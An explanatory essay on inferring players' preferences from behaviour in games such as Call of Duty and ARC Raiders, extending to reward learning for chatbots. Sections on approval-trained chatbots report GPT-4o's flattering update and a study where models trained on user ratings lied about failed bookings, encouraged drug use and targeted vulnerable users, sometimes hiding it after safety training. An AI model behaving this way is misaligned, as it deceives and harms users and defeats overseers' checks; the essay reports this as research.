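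Several explanations could reconcile the complaints with the return rates. The loudest critics may belong to the top tenth, who did come back more often when the company loosened the rules, in which case their opinions and behaviour agree. Other players may dislike close matches while playing them but dislike heavy defeats even more, without realising that the close matches replace them. Or they may be right that loose matchmaking is more fun on a good night, but return less often under it because they have fewer good nights. Return rates by skill group cannot separate these explanations. To do that, Activision would have to ask players in both halves of the test how much they enjoyed their matches, and report the answers by skill group.

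In another test, the company tightened the limits on skill, and 90% of players quit fewer matches. It decided against the change because the best players had a worse time. The company was weighing one group's experience against another's, and how much weight each group should get could not be determined from return rates or quit rates.

### From *Black Ops 7* to *Modern Warfare 4*

The next year, the company moved towards what the critics wanted. During a public trial of *Black Ops 7*, its developer Treyarch offered a mode that mostly ignored skill. GamesRadar+'s *Activision finally gives in and confirms Call of Duty Black Ops 7* (2025) reports that players praised the mode and complained when skill-based matching returned. On 9 October 2025, Treyarch announced that "open" matchmaking, with minimal consideration of skill, would be the default at launch. Pure Xbox's *Call Of Duty Dev Clarifies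 Skill-Based Matchmaking Options In Black Ops 7* (2025) adds that skill would still be an important factor in one list of modes. The open modes also kept players together between matches unless they chose to leave.

By December, Treyarch had seen "increased engagement" with the skill-based list and gave it a more visible place in the menu, according to Pure Xbox's *Skill-Based Matchmaking Is Becoming More Prominent Again In Black Ops 7 Multiplayer* (2025). In July 2026, the game reduced skill-based matchmaking again. *Call of Duty is further reducing skill-based matchmaking* (Mahmoud, 2026) links the change to the success of two older *Black Ops* games that the company had just re-released. In its announcement, quoted in Pure Xbox's *Call Of Duty Adds New 'Classic' Matchmaking In Response To Black Ops* (2026), the company said it had learned from "player data and community feedback".

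Then, in October 2026, *Modern Warfare 4* came out with no open matchmaking option. Highton (2026) reported this in *Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Doesn't Have Open Matchmaking Playlist* on the day of the multiplayer launch. The head of multiplayer at Infinity Ward, the game's studio, told an interviewer that he did not know whether anyone could perfect matchmaking. Webb (2026), in *Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Chief Addresses Matchmaking Backlash*, describes players' early reaction as harsh but notes that it came from a vocal group.

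These reversals neither confirm nor refute the 2024 test's findings. The open modes also kept players together between matches, so they differed from the skill-based list in more than matchmaking. People chose which list to play, so a rise in the use of one list may mean only that those who liked it had found it. Each game also competes with different rivals. The sequence does suggest that return rates weren't decisive even for a company that had measured them for five years. Activision had data in favour of considering skill and still launched a game that mostly ignored it, presumably because what players said about the game also mattered to its sales and reputation.

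### The case for trusting behaviour

Companies have a serious argument for treating continued play as a sign of satisfaction. Nobody has to play a game, and there are many others to choose from, so people who keep returning to one must be getting something from it. Surveys and online forums mostly attract people who like answering questions or arguing, but play records also include players who express their opinion only by leaving.

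Activision accepts that it has no direct measure of fun, and says it uses surveys as well as behaviour. It has found a strong negative correlation between quitting matches and the fun players report. This supports the company's case, but the correlation may not hold after a change aimed at reducing quitting. A penalty for leaving a match early, for example, would lower the quit rate without making matches more fun.

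Measures of behaviour also differ in how much they reveal. *CUPID* (2024) reports a live test of matchmaking for online battle games that measured the number of battles people played and their cancellations while waiting for a match. Cancelling is a fairly clear sign of impatience. The number of battles is harder to interpret, because people start another battle for many reasons. Returning after several days is probably better evidence of what a player values than starting another battle, since she has had time to think. But she may return out of habit, to keep up with friends or to collect a daily reward.

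Play time and players' reports sometimes rise together. Mi and Gao (2025), in *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, had 100 people play seven small games with and without a system that adjusted the difficulty when they seemed likely to leave. With the system, people played for longer and scored higher on a questionnaire measuring immersion, presence, flow and absorption. However, a person can be absorbed in a game and later regret playing it. The board-game experiment by Cutting and colleagues, by contrast, gave a slight hint that enjoyment and continued play could move in opposite directions.

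### Wanting to play and wanting to stop

The argument from behaviour depends on people doing what they think best. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) instead models users of online platforms as having two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one based on what they think their time is worth. Such users may keep scrolling or playing when, on reflection, they would rather stop. How long they stay doesn't, by itself, show which set of preferences the platform is satisfying.

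As an invented example, suppose a player wants to play three rounds in an evening. Each is worth 2 to her compared with whatever else she would do, but every round after the third is worth −1 because she has to get up in the morning. If she stops when she wants to, the evening is worth 6. Now the developer adds a countdown that starts the next round automatically. After the third round and each one that follows, she gives in and plays another 80% of the time. She now plays seven rounds on average, four more than she wanted, and the average value of the evening falls to 2.

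The developer could instead have made the game better. If new levels made her want seven rounds, each worth 2, the evening would be worth 14. In both cases the company's records would show an average of seven rounds, up from three. A randomised experiment wouldn't distinguish the two changes, because it would correctly measure the same increase for both. This is the identifiability problem again, but here it doesn't depend on the player's skill or knowledge.

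Temptation can reduce engagement. If the countdown worked 90% of the time, she would play nine extra rounds on average and the evening would be worth −3. A player who foresaw this would do better to delete the game, and the company would then record no rounds. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, users may leave a platform because they know they would overuse it. A developer that saw some of its heaviest users suddenly stop might conclude that they had got bored and mistakenly add more temptations.

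This argument shows what could be happening in a game, but not how often it happens. Many people who play seven rounds wanted to play seven. To find out, a company could randomly assign the change as before and ask players the next morning whether they were glad they had played that long. It could also let players set a limit in advance and count how many do. A player who asks the game to stop her after three rounds has expressed a preference that her play alone would not reveal. Ascarza and colleagues' experiment would have been a good opportunity to try this, because the easier boards might have worked in either way.

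### A lawsuit about hidden difficulty

In November 2020, three players sued Electronic Arts in California, alleging in *Zajonc v. Electronic Arts* that the company secretly made matches harder in the Ultimate Team modes of its *FIFA*, *Madden NFL* and *NHL* games. People build teams in these modes partly by buying packs with random contents, and the plaintiffs argued that harder matches pushed them to buy more. They cited the company's patent on difficulty adjustment.

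Electronic Arts denied the claim and said that it owned the patent but had never used the technology in those games. It gave the plaintiffs technical information and let them speak to its engineers, and they withdrew the case in early 2021. The case ended without a ruling on whether it would be lawful to adjust difficulty secretly to sell things.

The player's theory was plausible. The company in the puzzle-game experiment had also expected harder boards to bring in more money, but it found the opposite, although a solo puzzle game may be a poor guide to competitive football. A player can hardly test the theory from her own results. Activision points out that if every match were perfectly balanced, about 3% of players would still lose five out of five. Among a million players, that is around 31,000 people with a losing run that looks like sabotage. Thousands of hours of play could not settle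 the question, so the plaintiffs needed the company's engineers to answer it.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbot developers have had similar trouble when using their users' reactions as a reward. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and within days began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered people, agreed with them too readily and encouraged some of their bad ideas. In two published accounts, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It said this and several other changes had each looked beneficial, but together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

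A thumbs-up is an opinion, so it is closer to a survey answer than to a record of use. But the person giving it, like someone comparing two pieces of advice, has not yet acted on the answer, and if it flattered her she is not well placed to notice. OpenAI had also compared the new version with the old one on a small share of its users, who seemed to like it, though some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company relied on the measurements and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision. Because it had made several changes at once, its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the buttons.

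In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models solely to get good ratings from users, who were played by other language models. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. In one setting, a model that had failed to make a booking told the user it had succeeded, and got a good rating because the user had not yet found out. In another, a model acting as a therapist encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take drugs.

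They also made only some of the simulated users easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% were, the models learned to recognise them and treated everyone else normally. A developer who read a random sample of conversations would probably have missed the problem, and an average rating would have hidden it. Engagement-based matchmaking also treats people differently depending on how likely they are to leave, but it can only choose their opponents, whereas a chatbot can choose everything it says to them.

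The users in this study were simulated, and the researchers gave them their vulnerabilities, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many real people a chatbot would mislead. The results of trying to fix the problem are more worrying. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into the models' training, and in other runs used a second language model to remove manipulative conversations from the training data. These measures sometimes helped, but in some cases the models went on manipulating users in ways that were harder to detect.

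## What do players do when they know the game is judging their behaviour?

A player who knows that a game responds to how she plays can act to influence that response. Her recorded behaviour then depends on her beliefs about the software as well as her skill and tastes. Most player models are built on the assumption that people play as they would if the game weren't tracking their behaviour.

### Losing on purpose

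In their textbook on game design, Andrew Rollings and Ernest Adams describe a game that based each level's difficulty on how the player had done in the previous few. Players noticed and began to play badly just before the hard levels. According to GamingBolt's *15 Games With Dynamic Difficulty* (2018), *Homeworld 2* also made the next mission much easier for a player who took heavy losses or retired her fleet beforehand, because it adjusted the enemy fleet more sharply than the first *Homeworld* did. *Call of Duty* players use the term "reverse boosting" for losing matches on purpose to get weaker opponents.

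Losing on purpose can be sensible. In an invented example, each attempt at a hard level takes four minutes and a player passes 20% of the time, so she needs 20 minutes on average. If two deliberate deaths on the easy level before it, at a minute each, raise her chance of passing the hard level to 60%, she needs less than nine minutes on average, including the deaths. Anyone reading the log would think she had trouble with the easy level.

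Deliberate losses also make honest ones less informative. Suppose half of a game's players are weak, and that weak players fail an early level 60% of the time and strong players 10%. A player who fails then has an 86% chance of being weak. If half of the strong players start failing on purpose, that chance drops to 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. A developer who responds by giving less help after a failure will mostly hurt the players who are genuinely weak.

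Rollings and Adams concluded that designers should hide the adjustment. But the player who threw away two lives was also expressing a real preference for an easier next level. A difficulty menu would have let her say so without wasting two minutes or misleading anyone about her skill.

### Sorting players by aggression

*ARC Raiders*, which Embark Studios released in October 2025, gives players stronger reasons to mislead the software. Players enter a map full of hostile machines, collect loot and try to get out with it. They can cooperate, or kill and rob each other. Players call fights with the machines PvE (player versus environment) and fights between people PvP (player versus player).

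Embark had trouble interpreting what players thought of PvP even before *Arc Raiders* launched. The game began as a cooperative one about fighting machines, and the studio added PvP later. According to PC Gamer's *Arc Raiders received substantial negative PvP sentiment during testing*, testers complained so much that Embark nearly reversed the decision, but then realised that they were frustrated with the weapons and the matchmaking.

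In January 2026, Embark's chief executive, Patrick Söderlund, confirmed that players who avoided fighting others were more likely to be matched with similar players (GamingBolt, *ARC Raiders More Frequently Matches Friendlier Players Together*, 2026). According to PC Gamer's *Embark dispels myths about Arc Raiders' aggression-based matchmaking*, the design lead, Virgil Watkins, later said that the software could track who shot first but did not try to work out what anyone intended. If a bad player attacked a good one, missed every shot and died, the software recorded only that the good player had killed somebody. Watkins called the system "a bit of a blunt instrument" and did not mind if players changed their behaviour to influence it.

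That is a reasonable position as long as players can get a peaceful record only by being peaceful. Someone who holds her fire to get quieter matches is acting deliberately, but she still gives the software accurate information.

Some players tried to use the survey after each round to influence whom they would meet next. In February, Watkins said the answers had "zero factor" in matchmaking, according to GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders players predictably tried to rig matchmaking*. Embark had meant to ask whether the fights in that round had been good, but players used the survey to say whether they wanted PvP at all, so the studio got graphs that did not match what it was seeing in the game. The players' false belief about matchmaking therefore spoiled one of Embark's few direct measures of enjoyment.

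### Two corrections in May

Embark Studios' *Notes on The Matchmaking System* (20 May 2026) explained that the system placed players on a continuous scale, from those who almost always cooperated to those who fought a lot. Players with similar histories were more likely to meet, though the studio made no guarantees. Embark also admitted two errors in how it had estimated people's style of play.

The software had counted self-defence the same way as attack, so cautious players had looked more aggressive than they were. It had treated a response to somebody else's decision as evidence of the player's own tastes. The change made self-defence count for less, which made the ratings fairer but also gave aggressive players a reason to let the other side shoot first.

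The other error was to give too much weight to rounds in which little happened. MetaForge's *ARC Raiders Matchmaking Explained*, on a fan site, describes players lowering their ratings by entering without equipment and surrendering or letting a machine kill them. Embark has not published its formula, but suppose the rating is the share of rounds in which a player fights other people. Someone who does so in four rounds out of ten has a rating of 40%. If she then surrenders at once in ten more rounds, her rating falls to 20%. If each of those ten rounds counted for only a tenth of a normal one, it would fall only to about 36%.

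This correction removed an incentive to fake peaceful behaviour, since a player who wanted a lower rating now had to play proper rounds without fighting. She could still pad her record with uneventful rounds, but that takes longer. With the correction, the software may learn more slowly about people who avoid everybody because they want to be left alone, as their rounds also involve little contact with others.

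Embark assured players that a single shot or kill would not immediately put them in aggressive matches. In PC Gamer's *Embark busts 9 myths about Arc Raiders' aggression-based matchmaking*, a staff member replied that he had killed about two people in self-defence over the weekend and that his next match "was hell". Embark deliberately left room for surprises, so one bad match does not prove the assurance false, but players can hardly check it against their own experience either.

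### Three more changes in July

Many players behave differently with friends than alone. On 7 July, Embark Studios' *Live Update 1.36.0* (2026) gave each player separate records for solo, duo and trio rounds. Until then, a friendly solo player whose two squadmates liked fighting could end up in more aggressive solo matches because of what her trio did. The old system treated each player as having one style, whoever they played with. Separating the records corrected that but also removed a deterrent, because players could now attack people in trios without losing their peaceful solo matches.

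Splitting the records also left less evidence in each. If someone has played 10 rounds at each of the three squad sizes, one violent round changes the share of violent rounds in that size's record by ten percentage points, compared with about three in a combined record. According to PC Gamer's *Arc Raiders rats are cheating the matchmaking system*, players complained after this update that killing one aggressive Raider was enough to move them into violent matches. The smaller records may explain this, although Embark could have offset the effect by making ratings change more slowly.

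On 21 July, Embark began testing matchmaking that searched longer for squads of similar style and size. GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders makes matchmaking even friendlier as players continue to leave* reports that the studio was trying to improve matches at quiet times and in certain regions and map conditions. Players with very different styles had been meeting because too few suitable players were available, so the change improved how matchmaking used the ratings without changing the ratings themselves. But the more closely matches follow the ratings, the more a false rating helps someone who wants to rob peaceful players.

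A week later, the studio stopped counting self-defence altogether. GamesBeat's *Embark Studios releases update for ARC Raiders and collab with The Finals* gives the test's length as three weeks. DannehTV (2026), in *Live Update 1.39.0*, reproduced Embark's explanation of the rules. The squad that first damaged a member of another squad counted as starting the fight, and everyone in the other squad counted as defending. Long fights with a lot of damage counted far more than a stray hit or a brief exchange. Joining a fight between two other squads also counted as starting one.

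The change corrected what was left of the May error, since being attacked no longer worsened a peaceful player's rating. It also let a Raider kill people without affecting his rating, as long as they hit him first. PC Gamer reported that some players had begun jumping in front of others who were shooting at the Queen, one of the large machines. In the clip it describes, the man who did this then told everyone nearby that he was the victim, and other players killed the supposed attacker before he could explain.

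A single clip doesn't show how common this was, but the incentive follows from the rules. The table gives invented ratings for four players who each play ten rounds and have one serious fight in four of them. It assumes that, from May, self-defence counted a quarter as much as attack.

| What the player does in those four rounds | Before May | From May | July test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks other people | 40% | 40% | 40% |
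| Fights back when attacked | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Steps into someone's gunfire, then attacks them | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Hits that person by accident, then fights for her life | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Under the July rules, the man who provokes fights gets the same rating as someone who only defends herself, and his victim gets the same rating as an attacker. The lower weight for stray hits may not protect her. If he turns her accidental shot into a long fight, the fight counts heavily against her because she fired first.

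The rule about joining other people's fights has a similar problem. It stops a third squad from attacking two weakened ones and calling it defence. But as written, it would also count a Raider who rescues a stranger from a robber as having started a fight.

Embark could look for better evidence of who provokes whom. A Raider who repeatedly gets hit by people shooting at machines, and then usually kills them, would stand out in the logs. But players who learned of that check could vary the trick, perhaps by taking turns or by provoking people where there are no machines.

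### Keeping groups apart and offering a choice

Embark's next measures relied less on judging motives. Some friends had been entering solo matches at the same time to meet there and attack people who were playing alone. The studio began keeping groups it knew about in separate matches. Kicevski (2026) reports in *ARC Raiders Says Queue Teaming Fell 85% in 5 Days* that five days later, the practice had fallen by 85%, and the share of rounds it spoiled had dropped from about one in 50 to one in 300.

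Embark had mistakenly treated coordinated players as strangers, and it could correct this without finding out what any of them intended. These players now have an incentive to hide their connection, for example by using unfamiliar accounts, and Embark's figures may not include groups that have already done so. Players who meet during a round can still agree to cooperate, so the measure did not punish the friendliness the studio wanted to encourage.

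On 24 September, Embark also announced a test of player-versus-environment (PvE) matches, in which Raiders could not shoot each other. *Arc Raiders Will Test a PvE-Only Toggle Next Month* (Schroth, 2026) reported the news under a headline that gave 37% as the share of players who wanted to avoid each other. From 13 to 20 October, players could choose between the usual matches and PvE ones, which had less valuable loot and lacked five of the game's map conditions. *ARC Raiders' PvE Test Ended With 30 Million Rounds Played* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that they played more than 30 million PvE rounds. Embark called the response "polarizing" and planned to survey a representative sample of players from 22 October.

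The test let players choose peaceful matches, so the game no longer had to infer their wishes from fights they might not have wanted. Someone who wanted a peaceful round didn't have to build up a peaceful record first, and a robber gained nothing by claiming to be peaceful, because he couldn't shoot other players in PvE matches. But the choice gave players who mainly wanted loot a reason to pick PvE even if they didn't mind PvP. Reducing the loot in PvE matches weakened that incentive but made it harder to interpret why someone stayed in the usual matches, since they may have wanted peace but not enough to accept less loot.

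The number of rounds is hard to interpret too, because it measures engagement during a week when the mode was new and doesn't show how many people would keep choosing it. Kicevski (2026), in *ARC Raiders' PvE Test Has Some Players Missing the Threat*, describes a player who had badly wanted PvE and regretted it after two matches. A streamer found the mode "hollow" because it had no tension. But an informal review of more than 1,100 YouTube comments found far more praise than objections, and many supporters enjoyed calmer sessions with their families. The maker of the video warned that YouTube might have shown it mainly to people who already liked the idea.

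Some players were also hostile without using guns. One complaint described Raiders pushing others off ledges, blocking their access to loot and disrupting their escape. In a PvE match, a count of shots fired at other players would be zero for everybody, including these Raiders.

If peaceful players can leave the usual matches, those matches may change as well. Robbers would find fewer easy victims, and people who enjoy not knowing whether a stranger is friendly would meet fewer friendly strangers. Embark therefore has to consider more than what each person would choose for herself. In November, Söderlund said a permanent PvE mode would be easy to add and that "maybe people can choose what they like", according to GamesRadar+'s *A permanent Arc Raiders PvE mode would be easy to add*.

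### When players only believe that a game adapts

Players' beliefs can affect their experience even when the game hasn't changed. Denisova and Cairns (2015) tested this in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games* by having 21 people play the survival game *Don't Starve* twice. They told the players that the map would be random in one session and that an artificial intelligence would adapt it to them in the other. Both maps were random, but people reported being more immersed when they believed the game was adapting. A second experiment, in which 40 people each played under only one description, gave a similar result.

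Some players also described what the adaptation had done for them, but they disagreed about whether it had made the game easier or harder, as one would expect if they were finding patterns in random maps. These were small studies of short sessions, so they don't show how long the effect would last. A player who expects help and keeps dying may well become more annoyed than one who expects nothing.

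The result is a problem for any developer who announces a change and then asks whether players like it. Embark extended the protection for self-defence partly because people had responded well to the May change. They may have been having better matches, or been pleased that the studio had listened. A developer could separate these effects by randomly giving half of its players the change and telling half of each group about it. But measuring the placebo effect would mean telling some people about a change they had not received, which is easier to justify with laboratory volunteers, who learn the truth afterwards, than with customers.

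### Secrecy or disclosure

Rollings and Adams argue for secrecy because players can't exploit a rule they don't know about. Elie Gould, who reported on the *ARC Raiders* players stepping into gunfire, thought the matchmaking might have worked better when people knew little about it. Embark has another reason, which is to keep "some level of mystery" as part of the experience. A player who knew exactly whom to expect would lose much of the suspense of meeting a stranger.

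But secrecy is hard to keep up when thousands of people can compare their experiences. Players were surrendering on purpose before Embark explained how such rounds counted. Others guessed wrongly and distorted the surveys. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Embark says community feedback identified both errors it admitted in May, and players could hardly have complained that self-defence hurt their ratings without knowing the ratings existed. The players who sued Electronic Arts could not check their suspicions from their own matches, and the company gave them technical information only after they went to court.

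How much a developer can safely disclose depends on the rule. Embark could safely explain that surrendered rounds counted for little, because this gave players one less reason to surrender. Its definition of who starts a fight was more useful to players who wanted to cheat. The July notes may have taught players the trick, since the timing fits, but players could also have worked it out from the simple announcement that self-defence no longer counted. A developer has little reason to hide a rule if the easiest way for players to satisfy it is to behave as the developer hopes.

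Offering players a choice works best when they have no reason to lie. Someone who asks for an easier solo game gets one and harms nobody. Asking Raiders whether they are peaceful would be useless if robbers could say yes and still shoot people. The PvE matches avoided this problem by holding players to their choice. When a developer can't do that, they may have to combine the stated choice with evidence of how people behave.

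### Sincere feedback, teaching and strategy in reward learning

Most reward learning methods treat people's behaviour or judgements as sincere, apart from mistakes. A developer who uses the Bradley-Terry model, for example, assumes that someone who picks answer A usually does so because she likes it better. This assumption keeps the calculations simple and is reasonable when people gain nothing by misrepresenting their views. But it doesn't account for people who exaggerate, whether to help the system learn or to get their own way.

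*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. Both benefit when the robot learns it, so the person may do better by teaching the robot than by acting as she would alone.

In one of their examples, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1. If she did the same with the robot watching, it would make 90 more staples, for a total value of 92 ×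 0.51, or about 46.9.

If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 at first. But the robot, which expects her to be teaching, concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Under the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). Her choice helps the robot learn what it should do, even though it differs slightly from what she would do alone.

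Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information. This problem is still hard, but it is easier than the general two-agent problem. In simulations of a robot learning to move around a grid, the robot behaved better after demonstrations chosen to teach than after demonstrations that only maximised the demonstrator's own reward. A program played the person in these simulations, so the results show how useful good teaching could be but don't measure how well people teach.

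The robot also has to recognise when a person is teaching it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) proved that in games where both share a reward, a robot that can't tell whether the person is teaching is more robust if it takes their actions literally, as if they weren't. Their experiments with human data supported this. Game developers face the same difficulty, because one player may lose on purpose to get an easier level while another loses in the same way by accident.

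An assistance game also assumes that the person and the robot have the same goal. This assumption fits a player and a difficulty system that exists only to please her. It doesn't fit a player who robs others and his victims, who want different things from the same matchmaking software, or a group of people who train one chatbot but disagree about how it should behave.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied that last situation in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assumed that each rater may give false answers to pull the system towards her own preferences. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by doing this. They showed that existing RLHF methods, including some designed to respect a range of views, are not strategyproof, and that a single strategic rater can cause arbitrarily large harm to the group's overall welfare.

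Suppose five raters want a chatbot's formality set at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If the developer uses the average, the setting is 5, but the rater who wants 8 can raise it to 8 by claiming to want 23. If the developer uses the median, the setting stays at 5 whatever number above 5 she gives. She can change it only by reporting a number below 5, which moves it further from 8. Raters who only compare answers can exaggerate too. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who honestly chooses the more formal of two answers 70% of the time implies a gap of about 0.85 between their scores. If she exaggerates by choosing it 99% of the time, the implied gap is about 4.6.

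Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that estimates a separate reward function for each rater, takes the median of each parameter across raters, and then chooses the AI system's behaviour cautiously to allow for uncertainty. If the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, the method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and judgements grow. But they prove that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method does *k* times worse than the best possible policy, where *k* is the number of raters.

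One drawback of using the median to get honest ratings is that three people with a mild preference can outvote two who care a great deal, but a rule that gave more weight to strong feelings would reward people for exaggerating them. The median also doesn't protect against false identities. If the rater who wants a formality of 8 creates two extra accounts, the median rises from 5 to 6. A developer would also need something like Embark's check for coordinated players.

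The assumption that raters want to steer the system fits some raters better than others. A campaign group that floods a chatbot with ratings probably wants to change how the chatbot behaves. A contractor who compares answers for a fixed fee may never use the chatbot, and may care more about finishing quickly or agreeing with whoever checks her work. Making the method strategyproof would give her no reason to read the answers carefully.

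## Does a model fitted to some players hold for others, and for the same players later?

A developer who has fitted a model to some players would like to use it for new players and perhaps in the next game. The *Civilization IV* classifiers worked for six computer-controlled leaders but failed for six others. Human players also change with practice and tiredness, and sometimes because of the game itself.

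### From one game to another

*Short Literature Review for a General Player Model Based on Behavlets* (Cowley and Charles, 2016) proposes that a general player model needs some account of the player's psychology, how games are put together, and the actions possible in the particular game. Cowley and Charles call their own progress towards such a model incomplete. Most researchers have attempted the narrower task of predicting one feeling across several games. According to *The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset* (2021), an earlier attempt with three dissimilar games had only "moderate success".

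The AGAIN dataset was meant to give such attempts a better test. *Towards General Models of Player Experience* (Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2021) used a version in which 122 people played nine two-minute games, three each of racing, shooting and platform, and traced how their arousal rose and fell. The researchers trained models to predict whether arousal in each three-second stretch was higher or lower than its average up to that point in the session, which guessing would get right half the time.

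Some models used 13 general measurements available in all the games, such as the time elapsed, the score and the number of keys pressed. Others used 33 to 42 measurements designed for the game's genre, such as use of the accelerator in racing games. The table shows accuracy on new players for four of the nine games.

| Game | Genre measurements, trained on the same game | Genre measurements, trained on the other two | General measurements, trained on the other two |
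|---|---|---|---|
| *Heist!* (shooter) | 79% | 64% | 79% |
| *Run'N'Gun* (platformer) | 80% | 62% | 75% |
| *Solid* (racing) | 72% | 71% | 72% |
| *TinyCars* (racing) | 65% | 66% | 66% |

In six of the nine games, models that used genre measurements lost nine points of accuracy on average when applied to a new game. Models that used general measurements mostly kept their accuracy. But the two most influential measurements were elapsed time and score, which also tends to rise over time. These games get more intense over their two minutes of play, so the models had partly learned that players get more excited as time passes. Comparing them with a model given only elapsed time would have shown how much the other measurements added. Melhart and colleagues think the results are unlikely to hold for commercial games that people play over long periods.

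*Across-Game Engagement Modelling via Few-Shot Learning* (Pinitas, Makantasis and Yannakakis, 2024) used video instead of logs. Twenty viewers traced their engagement while watching one-minute clips from 30 first-person shooters. Conventional models trained on some of the games and tested on others were right 50 to 51% of the time, so they had learned nothing that carried over. The researchers then tried few-shot learning, in which a model is given a few labelled examples from the new game. With five examples per label, the best version averaged 93% accuracy.

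The second figure comes from a different task, though. The few-shot models had to choose among five labels, each naming a game and a level of engagement, such as "high engagement in *Doom*". Two of the four test sets had seven games and therefore 14 labels. When a test picks five of these at random, the chance that it includes both the correct label and the other label for the same game is only 4 in 13, given that the correct label is always included. A model that recognised every game but guessed the level of engagement would therefore be right 85% of the time. With ten labels it would be right 65% of the time, whereas the best models reached about 86%, so they had learned more than how to tell the games apart. But the examples came from the same minute of footage as the test images, so a model could do well by matching similar scenes. The test doesn't measure how well a model would do on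 the next hour of play, which a developer would want to know.

More examples don't always help, either. In the 2025 test of language models as judges of engagement, Melhart and colleagues found that extra examples made predictions worse for some games, possibly because the randomly chosen example frames looked unlike the one being judged. Luo and colleagues' method predicts arousal in four very different games, but researchers have to train it separately for each.

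### A vote and an average

A single model can also fail within one game if its players want different things. Suppose that 60% of players gain 1 from a harder mode, compared with the ordinary one, and 40% lose 3. The harder mode wins 60% of pairwise comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.4 higher. But the average change is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and moving everyone to the harder mode would do more harm than good. (This assumes that a point is worth the same to each player, which nobody can check directly.)

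Comparisons don't record how much people care. If the 40% lost only 1 each, the average change would be +0.2, but the votes would be the same.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the judge is. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

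They proved that a reward model trained on everybody's comparisons ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, provided that all pairs are equally common in the data. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. With two options, this is a majority vote, but with more, the winner can depend on which other options are included. Suppose the developer adds a third option, the ordinary mode with longer loading times, which is worth half a point less than the ordinary mode to everyone. The harder mode beats each alternative 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. The ordinary mode beats the harder one 40% of the time and the slow one every time, for an average of 70%. Adding an option that nobody wants has therefore moved the ordinary mode into first place, which is the better result in this case.

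Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. The ranking matches the average when people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every option. That condition fails here because players disagree only about the harder mode.

Their remedy is a model that predicts a range of scores for each option instead of one number. They tested it on comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. They then gave it pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One version of the new model did so 13% of the time when the researchers used the bottom of each answer's range as its score, and it was only two percentage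 points less accurate than the ordinary model at judging helpfulness. When they used the average instead, the same version scored the harmful answer higher 32% of the time, so the improvement came from using the bottom of the range.

If scores for the harder mode ranged widely, a developer would have reason not to impose it on everyone, but couldn't tell from the range alone which players to offer it to.

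### A reward model for each person

If the developer knew who liked the harder mode and gave it only to them, the average player would gain 0.6. If the developer instead classifies each player correctly with probability *q*, the average change is 0.6*q* − 1.2(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above two thirds. Below that, leaving everyone in the ordinary mode would be better.

For the same reason, researchers have been building personalised reward models for language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward model scores the two answers about equally, which helps neither user.

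The difficulty is getting enough data from each person. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a person's reward as a weighted sum of shared reward functions, so the model only has to learn a new user's weights. During training, they look for starting weights that become accurate after one small adjustment based on a few of that person's comparisons. They also give extra attention to people whose preferences are hard to learn.

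One test of the method used PRISM, a dataset with about six conversations from each of 1,287 people. A single shared model predicted people's choices 64.4% of the time. Earlier personalised methods did no better, at 61.5 to 64.4%, and the new method reached 65.3%. On a second dataset, in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts, the new method reached 69.6%, against 67.8% for the shared model, using 100 comparisons from each training user and 50 from each new user. These gains are real but small for the effort involved. The two-thirds threshold for sorting players into two groups doesn't apply directly to predicting a choice between two answers, but here too, slightly better predictions may not justify treating people differently.

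A version of the new method was right only about 38% of the time, worse than guessing, for the tenth of people in PRISM it served worst. Part of this is probably chance, because each person supplied few test conversations and the researchers selected the lowest scorers afterwards. Some of those people may also have unusual tastes, and an average over all users would hide how badly the model serves them.

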